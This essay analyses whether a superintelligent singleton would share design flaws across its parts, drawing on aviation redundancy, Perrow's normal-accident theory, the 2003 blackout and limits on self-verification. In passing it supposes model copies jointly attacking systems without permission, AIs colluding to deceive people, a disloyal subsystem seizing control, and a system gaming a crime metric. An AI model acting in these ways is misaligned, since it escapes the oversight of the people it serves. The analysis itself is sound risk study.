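Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more agents cannot raise that figure above 1.5. In the study's simulated market, ten honest agents were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

When many copies of a model misbehave at once, it might look like the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model take a hacking test, and 600 of them attack a system without permission. If each copy independently decided to attack, this would be strong evidence that a common design produces common misbehaviour.

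The evidence would be much weaker if the copies could also message one another. Some of the 600 might have joined because of what others wrote, and the other 400 did not join. A shared design might have made the copies receptive to one another's messages, much as Texas cytoplasm made corn susceptible to the blight, but investigators could not use the number that joined to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the messages. They would need to know how many copies would have attacked without any contact.

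## Does one controller mean one design?

The argument against a singleton is that if one system is in charge, all of its parts will have the same flaws. This conflates unity of control, where one agency makes the final decisions, with uniformity of design, where the parts carrying out those decisions are built the same way and so have the same design faults. Either property can exist without the other.

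### One authority, several designs

An aircraft needs a single set of orders because it can only go in one direction at a time. On the Boeing 777, a mechanical link between the captain's and the first officer's controls prevents them from sending the computers conflicting orders (Bartley, *Boeing B-777*, 2001). But the computers can differ in design and still follow the same orders.

The Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the company's airliners since the A320 have had two types of flight-control computer. On the A380, the two types use different processors, and different tools generate their software from different specifications. One type runs the elaborate functions, such as keeping the aircraft within safe limits. The other does less, so it is more robust. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers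 that run the elaborate functions stopped working. The engineers cite this as one of two cases in which having a second type helped to keep the system available.

Many independent organisations can also share one design. The companies whose computers crashed in the CrowdStrike outage had no common controller, and some competed with one another, but all had installed the same security software.

| | Parts share one design | Parts have different designs |
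|---|---|---|
| One controller | Ariane 501, with two identical inertial units | An Airbus, with two types of flight-control computer |
| Many controllers | Companies that installed CrowdStrike's software | South American farmers growing hundreds of potato varieties |

A superintelligence that ran the world could belong in either cell of the top row, so critics need a further reason to expect uniformity. Some writers on AI call a singleton "AI monotheism" and a plural world "AI polytheism". These labels describe only the number of controllers, not how each one works inside. Separate AIs might become more alike by exchanging parts of their trained weights, as bacteria exchange genes.

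### Why a singleton might become uniform

One reason a single controller may reuse one design is that copying a skill takes far less effort than teaching it again. The engineer Eric Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics, while an AI system can pass on a skill "at the cost of a software download".

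Copies can also pool what they learn. A million vehicles that share their experience gain it a million times as fast as one vehicle, and they split the cost of training. Drexler adds that if engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a particular vehicle has at most a one-in-a-million chance of encountering that error. Splitting the fleet among ten designs would leave each with a tenth of the experience. The designs could all learn from the same pool of data instead, but then they might learn the same mistakes.

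The one-in-a-million figure holds only if an error appears in one place first and can be corrected before it appears elsewhere. Ariane's two units failed too close together in time to allow a correction. Pooled learning works well against errors that arrive one at a time, but it doesn't protect against a trigger that reaches every copy at once.

A singleton might also find copies of itself easier to trust. A copy has the same goals and reasons in the same way, so its behaviour is easier to predict. Drexler lists similarity, including shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that help AI systems collude. He is concerned about AIs colluding to deceive people, but a singleton that wanted its parts to cooperate would want the same conditions. Copies could probably also exchange information in the form they process it, while parts with different designs might have to translate it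 first.

Suppose that each new design has a 1 per cent chance, independently of the others, of producing a subsystem that comes to pursue goals of its own. A singleton that only copies itself avoids this risk, while one that adds ten new designs has a 9.6 per cent chance of creating at least one disloyal subsystem. The singleton might tolerate an occasional failure if the other subsystems could contain it, but even a small chance might be too much if one disloyal subsystem could seize control of the rest. Copying preserves the singleton's existing goals, including any flaw in them.

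Each additional design also needs its own testing and corrections. Even Airbus reduces this work by running different software on hardware of basically the same design in the two channels of each flight-control computer. Its automatic coding tools also let engineers reuse software from one aircraft programme in another, as Ariane 5's engineers did with the routine that destroyed the rocket.

### Why it might keep several designs

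Drexler doubts that advanced AI will be one uniform agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, it consists of many systems that each do a limited job, including developing new systems. Driving a car and proving a theorem require different skills, and he expects developers to get better results by training each skill in depth and then combining them. A system trained only on roads, for example, might be poorly prepared for a child chasing a ball, which it would see more often in playgrounds. The model describes how capabilities might fit together, and a world government could use such services as easily as rival firms could.

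Specialisation does not provide redundancy. A steering system and a translation system may have nothing in common, but neither can take over when the other fails.

Specialised systems may also differ less than they appear to. Since Drexler wrote, developers have built general language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and they often make specialised systems by training one of these models further. Those systems can inherit the original model's faults, much as corn hybrids with different nuclear genes all had the Texas cytoplasm.

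A singleton has a better reason to maintain real alternatives, which is to catch its own mistakes. Developers of complex systems compare competing proposals, commission independent reviews and have one team attack another's work. Drexler notes that all these methods depend on independent contributors. He also reports an argument that superintelligent agents with the same knowledge, objectives and decision theory would be "effectively equivalent", in which case extra agents would add no independent check. A singleton that valued its own survival would have a selfish reason to avoid such equivalence.

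A single controller would also know the engineering record, from Ariane to the student programs of 1986, and might be able to act on it more effectively than rival powers could. The teams designing Airbus's two types of computer used to choose their electronic components separately. As the number of suppliers fell, the teams became more likely to choose some of the same components, so they now agree to choose different ones. Traverse and colleagues describe this as a move from "random" dissimilarity to managed dissimilarity. Rival powers that buy from the same few suppliers have nobody to impose such an agreement, and may not know how much their systems have in common. A single controller could therefore end up with more diversity than a group of competitors.

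A single controller could require designs to differ, but only in the ways it thought of. Comparing two teams' component lists, for example, would not reveal that both teams had misunderstood the same equation.

Variants may also become easy to produce. Coding agents have already written dozens of versions of the 1986 program, and a superintelligence could write thousands. But the easiest way to write that many is to use the same process for all of them, which limits how different they can be. This happened when one model wrote several solutions to the same programming-contest problem.

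### What the variants would still share

Even if a singleton diversified its parts as thoroughly as it could, they might still have important things in common. Littlewood and Strigini divide the threats to a pair of programs into three levels. The top level is mistakes in the basic structure or algorithms, the middle is coding mistakes, and the bottom is defects in the compilers, operating systems and hardware that the programs rely on. Diversity at one level also helps at the levels below it. Two teams with different algorithms will probably also write different code, which makes them less likely to encounter the same compiler bug. But if two teams write the same faulty algorithm in different languages, both programs will have the fault.

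Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers generally think the most threatening problems arise at the top level, in the requirements and the main algorithms. Diversity can also be more expensive and harder to apply correctly there than at lower levels. A single controller might therefore easily vary its processors and code while leaving its most dangerous faults in place.

A singleton's final goals are its highest-level requirement. If two parts had different final goals and neither could overrule the other, the world would have two powers instead of one. A singleton could still give its parts opposing tasks, for example by having one look for weaknesses in another's plans. But both tasks would serve the same final goals, so a mistake in those goals would affect both.

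Parts with different designs can still depend on the same information. On an Airbus, both types of computer rely on the same three units for data about the aircraft's speed, attitude and movement. When all three fail, the computers stop keeping the aircraft within its safe limits and switch to a simpler method of control. A singleton could supply its parts with separate data and prevent them from sharing conclusions. Drexler similarly recommends giving systems only the information their tasks require. But each part would then have less information, and the singleton would lose some of the benefit of pooling experience.

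A shared design process is harder to avoid. Airbus uses different coding tools for its two types of computer, so a fault in one tool should not affect both. But the simulators that check its specifications generate code with a tool that shares parts with the one used for the flight software. Traverse and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the simulations a stronger test. It could also let a fault in the shared parts go undetected, just as CrowdStrike's own check missed the bad update.

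A singleton could create two separate processes for designing variants, but the variants would still have a common origin because the singleton would design both processes. Separating the processes might stop a random slip from reaching every variant, since the singleton would have to make the same slip twice. It would be less effective against a false belief that the singleton held while designing both processes.

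### Who settles disagreements?

Different designs are useful partly because they sometimes disagree, but something must then choose between their answers. In a machine with three computers, a voter does this. Suppose a wrong answer would win the vote on three flights in a million, and the voter fails on ten in a million. The system then fails on about thirteen flights in a million, and improving the computers can't bring that below ten.

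Boeing's solution is to repeat the vote in each of the 777's three main flight computers. Each computer has three processing lanes that, FlightGlobal reports, perform identical calculations on different microprocessors. It compares its own command with those of the other two computers and sends the middle value to the electronics that move the control surfaces. If two computers command 4 and 5 degrees of movement and a faulty third commands 20, all three send 5.

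Repeating the vote keeps the aircraft from depending on a single voter, but all three computers follow the same rule, so a mistake in it would affect them all. The 777 also has a "Direct" mode, in which simpler, mainly analogue electronics stop using the flight computers' commands.

In each Airbus flight control computer, one channel gives commands and the other monitors it. The computers do not vote with one another. If the two channels' results differ too much, that computer disconnects itself and the next one takes over. This works because another computer is ready and the engineers decided the order in advance.

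A singleton would often face harder choices than a voter can settle. A voter can be simple because it only compares outputs, but if three subsystems propose three different economic policies, there may be no majority and no middle value. Choosing among them requires a judge that can evaluate the policies themselves. Such a judge could also reject a mistake that most of the subsystems share, which a majority vote would pass on. But a judge complex enough to do this could make mistakes of its own.

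Let each of N subsystems be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. When some are right and some are wrong, let the judge choose a wrong answer with probability j. The probability that the whole system is wrong is

pᴺ + j(1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ).

The first term covers questions that every subsystem gets wrong, and the second covers disputed questions that the judge gets wrong. If p and j are both 0.1, three subsystems and a judge are wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as a majority vote of three. With ten subsystems, the rate rises to 6.5 per cent, because they disagree more often and the judge has more chances to err. As the number of subsystems grows, the error rate approaches the judge's own 10 per cent.

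A real judge might do better by considering how many subsystems gave each answer. If the subsystems' errors were independent, a simple majority of nine would be wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But subsystems with a common origin will not err independently, and a judge that deferred to the majority would repeat their shared errors. A judge with the same origin might share those errors too, and today's AI judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own.

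The singleton could appoint several judges of different designs, but they would sometimes disagree, and it would need a final rule for choosing between them. It could also have an equivalent of the 777's Direct mode, which would bypass the judge in an emergency. If the judge decided when to use this mode, a faulty judge might never do so. If another part of the system could use it even when the judge ruled against it, that part would have final authority, and a fault there could affect everything below it.

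## What happens when one controller links everything?

A singleton with excellent subsystems and a sound judge could still suffer a disaster, because working parts can affect one another in harmful ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems cannot avoid accidents of this kind. He developed the theory after writing a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory matters here because a singleton would connect systems that separate organisations now run.

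### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow places systems on two scales. One is interactive complexity, the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways their operators did not foresee. On an assembly line, each stage affects mainly the next, so a stoppage is easy to understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault can appear somewhere that seems unrelated. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow lists the features that make interactions complex, including parts that sit close together, feedback loops, controls that interact, and common-mode connections, where several parts depend on the same component. The list also includes indirect information and limited understanding, which concern the operators as much as the machine.

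The other scale is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, there is little time or slack before a failure in one part reaches the next. Operators cannot delay or reorder steps, only one method works, and the only buffers are those the designers put in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can replace one who falls ill and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

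Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled can have what Perrow calls system accidents. In these, several failures, perhaps all small, combine in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and spread before anyone can stop them. He calls them "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, but stresses that they are rare. Most accidents start with a component failure that somebody could have prevented.

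### Three Mile Island, step by step

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that worked certain valves, as it had at least twice before. Without the pumps, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor, so its cooling water became hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped the reactor shut itself down. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent of the normal heat, which the cooling water had to remove.

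Backup pumps started, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights for these valves, and the operator did not notice the other.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, so they did not know that cooling water was escaping.

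Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The plant had no gauge for the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising, first because the water heated and expanded, and later because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, which made it harder to pick out the important ones.

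The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve in the same line. Perrow credits this to the insight of a person who had just arrived. Over half the core melted, but the containment held. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

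Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the operators would have handled each one easily on its own. Investigators found that one of these, the closed backup valves, deprived the steam generators of water for only eight minutes and did no significant harm except to distract the operators.

The company could have repaired the leak, trained its operators better and installed a gauge, so a sceptic could blame these events on avoidable mistakes. Perrow accepts that the company's staff did not seem to have tried very hard, but he argues that greater effort would have delayed such an accident without ruling it out. His theory gives no accident rate, so a long run without accidents does not refute it. The theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez were not true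 system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each.

### Central command or local judgement?

Tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of management. When failures spread fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, someone at the centre must give orders that everyone follows immediately. But when interactions are complex, the centre will often misread events, so the people closest to the fault need freedom to investigate and improvise. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to run one system both ways, and he found that risky systems were usually too centralised. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling, which would make them less efficient. He wanted society to abandon some of the most dangerous ones.

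A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, was more hopeful. It studied air traffic control, nuclear power operations and naval aircraft carriers, which it called high-reliability organisations because they did hazardous work with few serious accidents. It attributed this record to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every rank. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt the landings. The psychologist Karl Weick explained that an organisation can combine central command with independent action if it first teaches everyone the same assumptions and priorities, because each person will then decide roughly as the centre would have.

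A superintelligent singleton could take Weick's idea much further than a navy can. Its copies would share a common outlook from the start, so each could act on the spot and still fit in with the rest. The singleton would have to delegate some decisions anyway. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least a fifth of a second, and the equipment that protects power lines often has to act faster than that.

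But Perrow wanted local judgement because people close to a fault can notice what the centre has misunderstood, and a copy of the centre is less likely to notice it.

Sagan, a political scientist, tested both schools against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found the high-reliability view inadequate. According to Perrow, competing group interests had made training ineffective and had often kept the organisations from learning from their accidents. A singleton might do better than a military organisation in this respect, since parts that share the same goals have less reason to hide near misses from one another.

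### What a world controller would join together

Perrow's theory suits a single hard-wired system, such as a plant or an aircraft. He came to doubt that the whole world is such a system after the date change in 2000, which many older computers could misread. Cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed in various places, but the failures stayed separate, partly because of widespread repairs and alert staff. Perrow also suggested that much of the world is more like a web than a grid, with overlapping connections that provide many ways around a failure, including some that no engineer planned.

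Energy, food, finance and defence already depend on one another, but different organisations run them with their own forecasts and reserves. These differences slow the spread of errors, and a single controller might remove them. Suppose it wrongly forecasts a mild winter. It sends gas from storage to fertiliser factories, plans a larger harvest, lends money against that harvest and moves military fuel elsewhere. Each decision makes sense given the forecast, but all of them fail when the cold comes. If many organisations had made these decisions, some would probably have used a different forecast.

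Joining the sectors also multiplies the possible combinations of failures. Suppose that each of the four sectors has 100 parts and that an accident, like the one at Three Mile Island, takes four failures at once. If parts can affect only others in their own sector, there are about 15.7 million possible combinations of four. If any part can affect any other, there are about 1.05 billion, or 67 times as many. Nearly all would be harmless, but nobody could test them all to find the few dangerous ones.

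Luck would protect people less if one controller linked everything. Perrow reports that American chemical plants had 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal. None became a catastrophe, because that also takes the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and no warning. If those conditions hold at one site in twenty, a single release probably won't become a catastrophe, but a controller error that causes releases at 100 sites at once would lead to about five.

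The controller is also part of the system it has to predict. Its orders change the prices, stocks and behaviour it is forecasting. Its computers need power from the grid they manage, so a blackout could disable the controller that has to restore power.

A single controller could also prevent some failures. They often start where two organisations meet, because each has its own standards, records and duties. The note *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* treats the interface between two parts as a part that can itself fail. A single controller could standardise or remove these interfaces, and it could see the state of every sector at once.

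A single controller would also have no competitors, so it could take its time. Perrow observes that competition pushes the owners of risky plants to run them hotter, faster and bigger. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applies Perrow's theory to AI and expects the danger to be greatest where rivals compete on speed, as on a battlefield, because they have reason to deploy poorly tested systems.

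### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a useful test of whether a single controller would have prevented it, because many organisations were running one connected power grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it affected an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

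The trouble began at 12:15 at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the grid across part of the region. Its software estimated the state of the grid from measurements, but it counted an out-of-service line as working, so the estimate did not match the measurements. An analyst corrected the error by 13:07 but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because another line, in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and failed at 14:02. A neighbouring overseer, PJM Interconnection, was responsible for that line, and MISO's software received no automatic notice of the failure. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said that the Ohio line was in service. MISO telephoned PJM about twenty minutes later, learned that the line was out and had a working analysis at 15:41.

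A single overseer would probably have avoided the second problem, which arose at a boundary. The first arose inside MISO's own territory, so merging the two organisations would not have prevented it. MISO's mistake was finally corrected through a call to another organisation that kept its own records. A world controller with only one database would have no outside records to check a false entry against.

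At 13:31 a large generator near Cleveland shut down. FirstEnergy, the utility in charge there, did not analyse whether it could now cope with losing a major line as well. A capable controller would have run that analysis, but a capable utility would have done so too. The investigators' simulations showed that after the next line failed, at 15:05, further losses would overload the system beyond its emergency limits, which would not have happened with the generator running.

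FirstEnergy's control room lost its alarms at 14:14, and by 14:54 both the main server and its backup had failed. The company's computer staff knew about the problem, but the operators did not. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the electricity industry's own analysis, the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect it. A single controller would presumably have shared the information between its own parts. But any controller that doesn't know its alarms have failed will take the lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. MISO, PJM and another utility called FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, and its operators still did not recognise the emergency. Outsiders can notice what an operator has missed, but this helps only if the operator believes them.

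Starting at 15:05, FirstEnergy lost three major lines in less than an hour when they touched overgrown trees, and other lines had to carry more power. *Overseers Missed Big Picture as Failures Led to Blackout* (Lipton, Perez-Pena and Wald, 2003) describes how operators at PJM and MISO, believing the problems were routine, discussed the lost lines by telephone 22 minutes before the blackout. A single controller's advantage would have been greatest at this point, because it could have combined what PJM, MISO and FirstEnergy each knew and deliberately cut off some customers around Cleveland to relieve the remaining lines.

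At 16:05:57 one more line failed, and NERC judged that the cascade was difficult or impossible to stop after that. Lines across Michigan began disconnecting at 16:10:36, and nine seconds later the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Each automatic device was acting locally to protect its own equipment. A fast controller might have chosen better places to split the grid, but if it had wrong information about the grid's state, it would have split it badly just as quickly.

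Cutting a connection does not always contain a failure. An early account, the New York Times' *Blame for the blackout?* (2003), describes how the utility serving southern Ohio disconnected itself to save its overloaded lines, after which Cleveland drew power from elsewhere and the strain shifted with it. Quebec was better protected because it trades power with Ontario and New York through converters that change the current to a different form and back. The converters let power through but blocked the swings that brought down Quebec's neighbours.

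The blackout is therefore better evidence about divided control than about separate powers. One controller would have removed some of the confusion, but the physical connection that carried the failure from Ohio to New York would have remained.

### Would a more capable mind face less complexity?

If interactions are complex because operators fail to understand them, then a system can be complex for one operator and simple for another. Perrow's definition allows this reading, and so does his account of how technologies have changed. He describes most risky systems as becoming simpler or more loosely coupled with experience, and notes that jet engines have less complex interactions than the piston engines they replaced.

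Three Mile Island supports the idea too. The plant had no direct sign that the relief valve was open, but it had many indirect ones. The temperature in the drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. An alarm at 4:11 showed water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, and pressure in the reactor was falling while the temperature stayed constant. A mind that could consider all these signs together and reason quickly would probably have found the open valve within minutes, using only the instruments already there.

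Other sources of complexity would remain however intelligent the controller was. It can reason only from its instrument readings, so it cannot detect a wrong reading that agrees with all the others. It also cannot test a billion combinations of failures one by one, although a good theory of the system could rule out most of them.

A more capable mind would also build more ambitious systems. American power companies enlarged a small navy reactor design to save money, and Perrow thinks they made it too large to be safe. If a superintelligence expanded its systems until it again reached the limits of its understanding, it would face as much complexity as its predecessors did, with far more at stake.

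Finally, the controller would add complexity of its own. Maas points out that neural networks are opaque and that nobody can formally prove how they will behave. He also worries that people may not recognise near misses in AI systems, so a disaster could come with few warnings. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, also apply Perrow's framework and expect algorithms to interact directly as they spread. These arguments concern systems that humans build and supervise, and they apply to a singleton only if it understands its own workings as poorly as people understand today's models.

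### Safeguards, slack and firebreaks

Safeguards added to prevent these failures are themselves parts that can interact with the rest of the system. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that added precautions can create new kinds of accident. The publisher's summary gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Sagan developed the point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He described three ways extra guards could make a site less secure. A new guard may introduce a fault that defeats the others, for example by secretly working for the attackers. Guards may pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to be watching. Managers who feel safer may also take greater risks.

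Suppose each guard independently misses 10 per cent of intruders and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor who can let an intruder past all the others. An intruder succeeds about 10.1 per cent of the time against one guard, 1.2 per cent against two and 0.40 per cent against three. The figure then rises to 0.41 per cent with four guards and 1 per cent with ten. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them, including the shared fault.

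A singleton could tell each of its parts which checks no other part will do, which might prevent inattention. Overconfidence is harder to avoid, because each improvement in safety makes it tempting to run the world with smaller reserves, and there would be no rival whose smaller losses could expose the mistake.

Maas mainly recommends making AI systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, limiting their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were built for, and using varied designs. Slack, such as spare fuel, also makes systems less tightly coupled. In the 2003 blackout some areas waited four days for power, and a hospital there with five days of fuel could keep running until power returned. Spare fuel costs money even in years without a blackout, so firms that compete on price are tempted to do without it. A singleton could require hospitals and other services everywhere to keep it.

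Slack also protects against some of the controller's own errors. A town with a month's grain in its own warehouse can survive a bad harvest plan for a month, unless the controller orders the warehouse emptied. A firebreak between regions has the same weakness if it opens and closes on the controller's command, because a mistaken controller might not open it, or might open it in the wrong place. The warehouse and the firebreak protect reliably against the controller's mistakes only if they work without its permission. Someone in the town would need the power to lock the warehouse and refuse the order. If every region could refuse any order, the world would no longer have a single decision-maker.

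## Which of its own flaws could a superintelligence find?

A singleton has to find most of its own mistakes, because no equal power exists to point them out. Some would be easy to find and others nearly impossible, largely because a fault can be detected only where its effects disagree with something that does not share it. Knight and Leveson could spot wrong answers in 1986 because they had a 28th program to compare with the other 27. CrowdStrike's checking program passed the faulty update because both relied on the same wrong number.

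A flaw can show up as a disagreement with another copy, a written specification, a measurement, a prediction or a person who expected something else. An engineer who knew how fast Ariane 5 would build up horizontal velocity could have found its fault by reading the code, because the planned trajectory would produce a number larger than the code could hold.

A fault can stay hidden because nothing has triggered it, or because everything that might contradict the faulty system is wrong in the same way. When something does contradict it, somebody has to take the disagreement seriously, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do before the 2003 blackout.

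### Six kinds of flaw

The last column of this table gives rough judgements for a capable system that is looking for its own mistakes.

| Flaw | What could disagree with it | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copy | Undamaged copies, or a checksum | Very high |
| Coding error | The specification | High if the specification is exact |
| Gap in the specification | Events or people the specification left out | Moderate, often after the harm |
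| Bias in weighing evidence | Outcomes of past forecasts, or a mind with other biases | High where outcomes arrive soon, low elsewhere |
| False belief about conditions never met | A theory that rests on other evidence, or the conditions themselves | Low until the conditions arrive |
| Mistaken goal | People or records that hold the intended goal | Easy to notice, hard to accept as a fault |

Damage to a copy is the easiest flaw to find. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and recalculating it after any change to the file almost always gives a different number. With a 256-bit checksum, random damage has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. The damage can then be repaired by comparing several copies and taking the majority value of each bit. Suppose each bit of a trillion-bit file has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping. A single copy would contain about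 a million errors. A vote among three copies would leave about three, and a vote among five would leave none 99,999 times in 100,000.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that methods like these could preserve an AI's goals for millions of years or more. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer claims that an aligned AI could give its successor enough error-correcting codes to prevent nearly all corruption until the heat death of the universe. Another replies that this credits the codes with a "magical quality" across levels of abstraction. The first writer is right that the codes can keep the stored bits the same, but a system that learns has to change many of its bits on purpose, and a checksum cannot tell an improvement from a mistake. The codes would also preserve any flaw in the original.

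A coding error is a mismatch between a program and its specification. Engineers can find one by testing the program's output against the specification. They can also try to prove mathematically that the program meets the specification on every input, including untested ones. A proof that Ariane's number always fitted into 16 bits would have succeeded with Ariane 4's trajectory and failed with Ariane 5's. But the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a proof that relied on it might also have missed the fault.

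Littlewood and colleagues point out that deciding whether a program has failed usually requires a specification complete enough to settle the question for every possible demand. If the specification omits a case, a program can do harm in that case and still pass every test. Suppose designers tell a system to protect the power supply of hospitals during shortages. It might cut off a house where somebody depends on a ventilator. The patient's family would notice, but no test would fail, because nobody had included such houses in the specification.

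Biases in weighing evidence are harder to see, because a biased mind examines itself with the same bias. Suppose a singleton thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its economic policy is harmful, then receives five independent reports of harm, each three times as likely to appear if the policy is harmful as if it is not. Weighed correctly, the reports raise the chance of harm to 71 per cent. If the singleton discounts criticism and treats each report as 1.1 times as likely, its estimate rises to only 1.6 per cent and it sees little reason to investigate.

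Comparing a system's past forecasts with what happened can expose a bias. If it is wrong in ten of a hundred forecasts made with 99 per cent certainty, it is overconfident. This check works well for questions that events soon settle, such as next week's demand for electricity, but badly for a choice between two policies, because nobody finds out what the rejected one would have done.

A false belief about conditions that have never occurred is consistent with all the evidence so far. For example, every update before July 2024 was consistent with the belief that CrowdStrike's template was sound.

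A system's internal reviews could miss a mistake in its goal. Suppose designers want less crime and give a system the goal of reducing reported crime. The system could succeed by making crimes harder to report. Every internal review would measure success by reported crime, so it would show that the policy was working. A victim would see the mistake at once, but complaining would change the policy only if the system's goal gave complaints some weight.

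### Limits on proof

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a particular behaviour, unless every program has that behaviour or none does. This result, known as Rice's theorem, may not settle whether a machine can verify itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an inspector could always tell whether a program would ever order a missile launch. Take any program P that cannot order a launch itself, and write a new program that runs P and then orders a launch if P finishes. The inspector's answer for the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can settle that question for every program, so the inspector cannot exist.

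A singleton would need to check only its own programs, though, and it could write them in a form that makes proofs easy. It could also use an inspector that sometimes answers "unsure" and approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such an inspector would reject some harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from finding a particular flaw. If a program will eventually order a launch, a long enough simulation under the right inputs will reveal it, although no simulation can show that a program running indefinitely never will. The theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite, but the number of possible states is far too large to check one by one.

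The other result concerns trust between an agent and its successors. *Tiling Agents*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The original agent wants assurance that all of them will keep its goals. Suppose it acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and wants a successor that follows the same rule. It must first accept that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent must accept that its own proofs are always right.

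If a superintelligence reasons from a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that everything provable from those axioms is true. It can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every X, it could do so for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, and the axioms would be inconsistent. It therefore can't prove that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor's own successor would need weaker ones still. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in their 2013 paper on tiling agents.

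The obstacle rules out blanket approval of everything a successor might prove, but the agent can still check a particular proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that an agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. The paper sketches results for agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. It assumes, among other things, that an agent's prospects depend only on its outward behaviour. An agent that plans all its actions in a single calculation then never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself.

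No realistic agent can plan everything at once. For an agent that decides case by case, the simplest proof also assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try alternatives. Their theorems concern whether an agent would want to change itself, not whether it should. An agent with a false belief could satisfy all the assumptions and pass the belief on to every successor.

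### Failures too rare to measure

Where proof is unavailable, engineers rely on testing, but very rare failures take too long to appear. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT).

Suppose a flight-control program has run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. If its true rate were one failure in a billion hours, the chance of such a run would be 37 per cent. If the rate were three in a billion, the chance would still be 5 per cent. The test therefore gives 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below three in a billion. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion would take three billion failure-free hours.

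In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, so it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure, and they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

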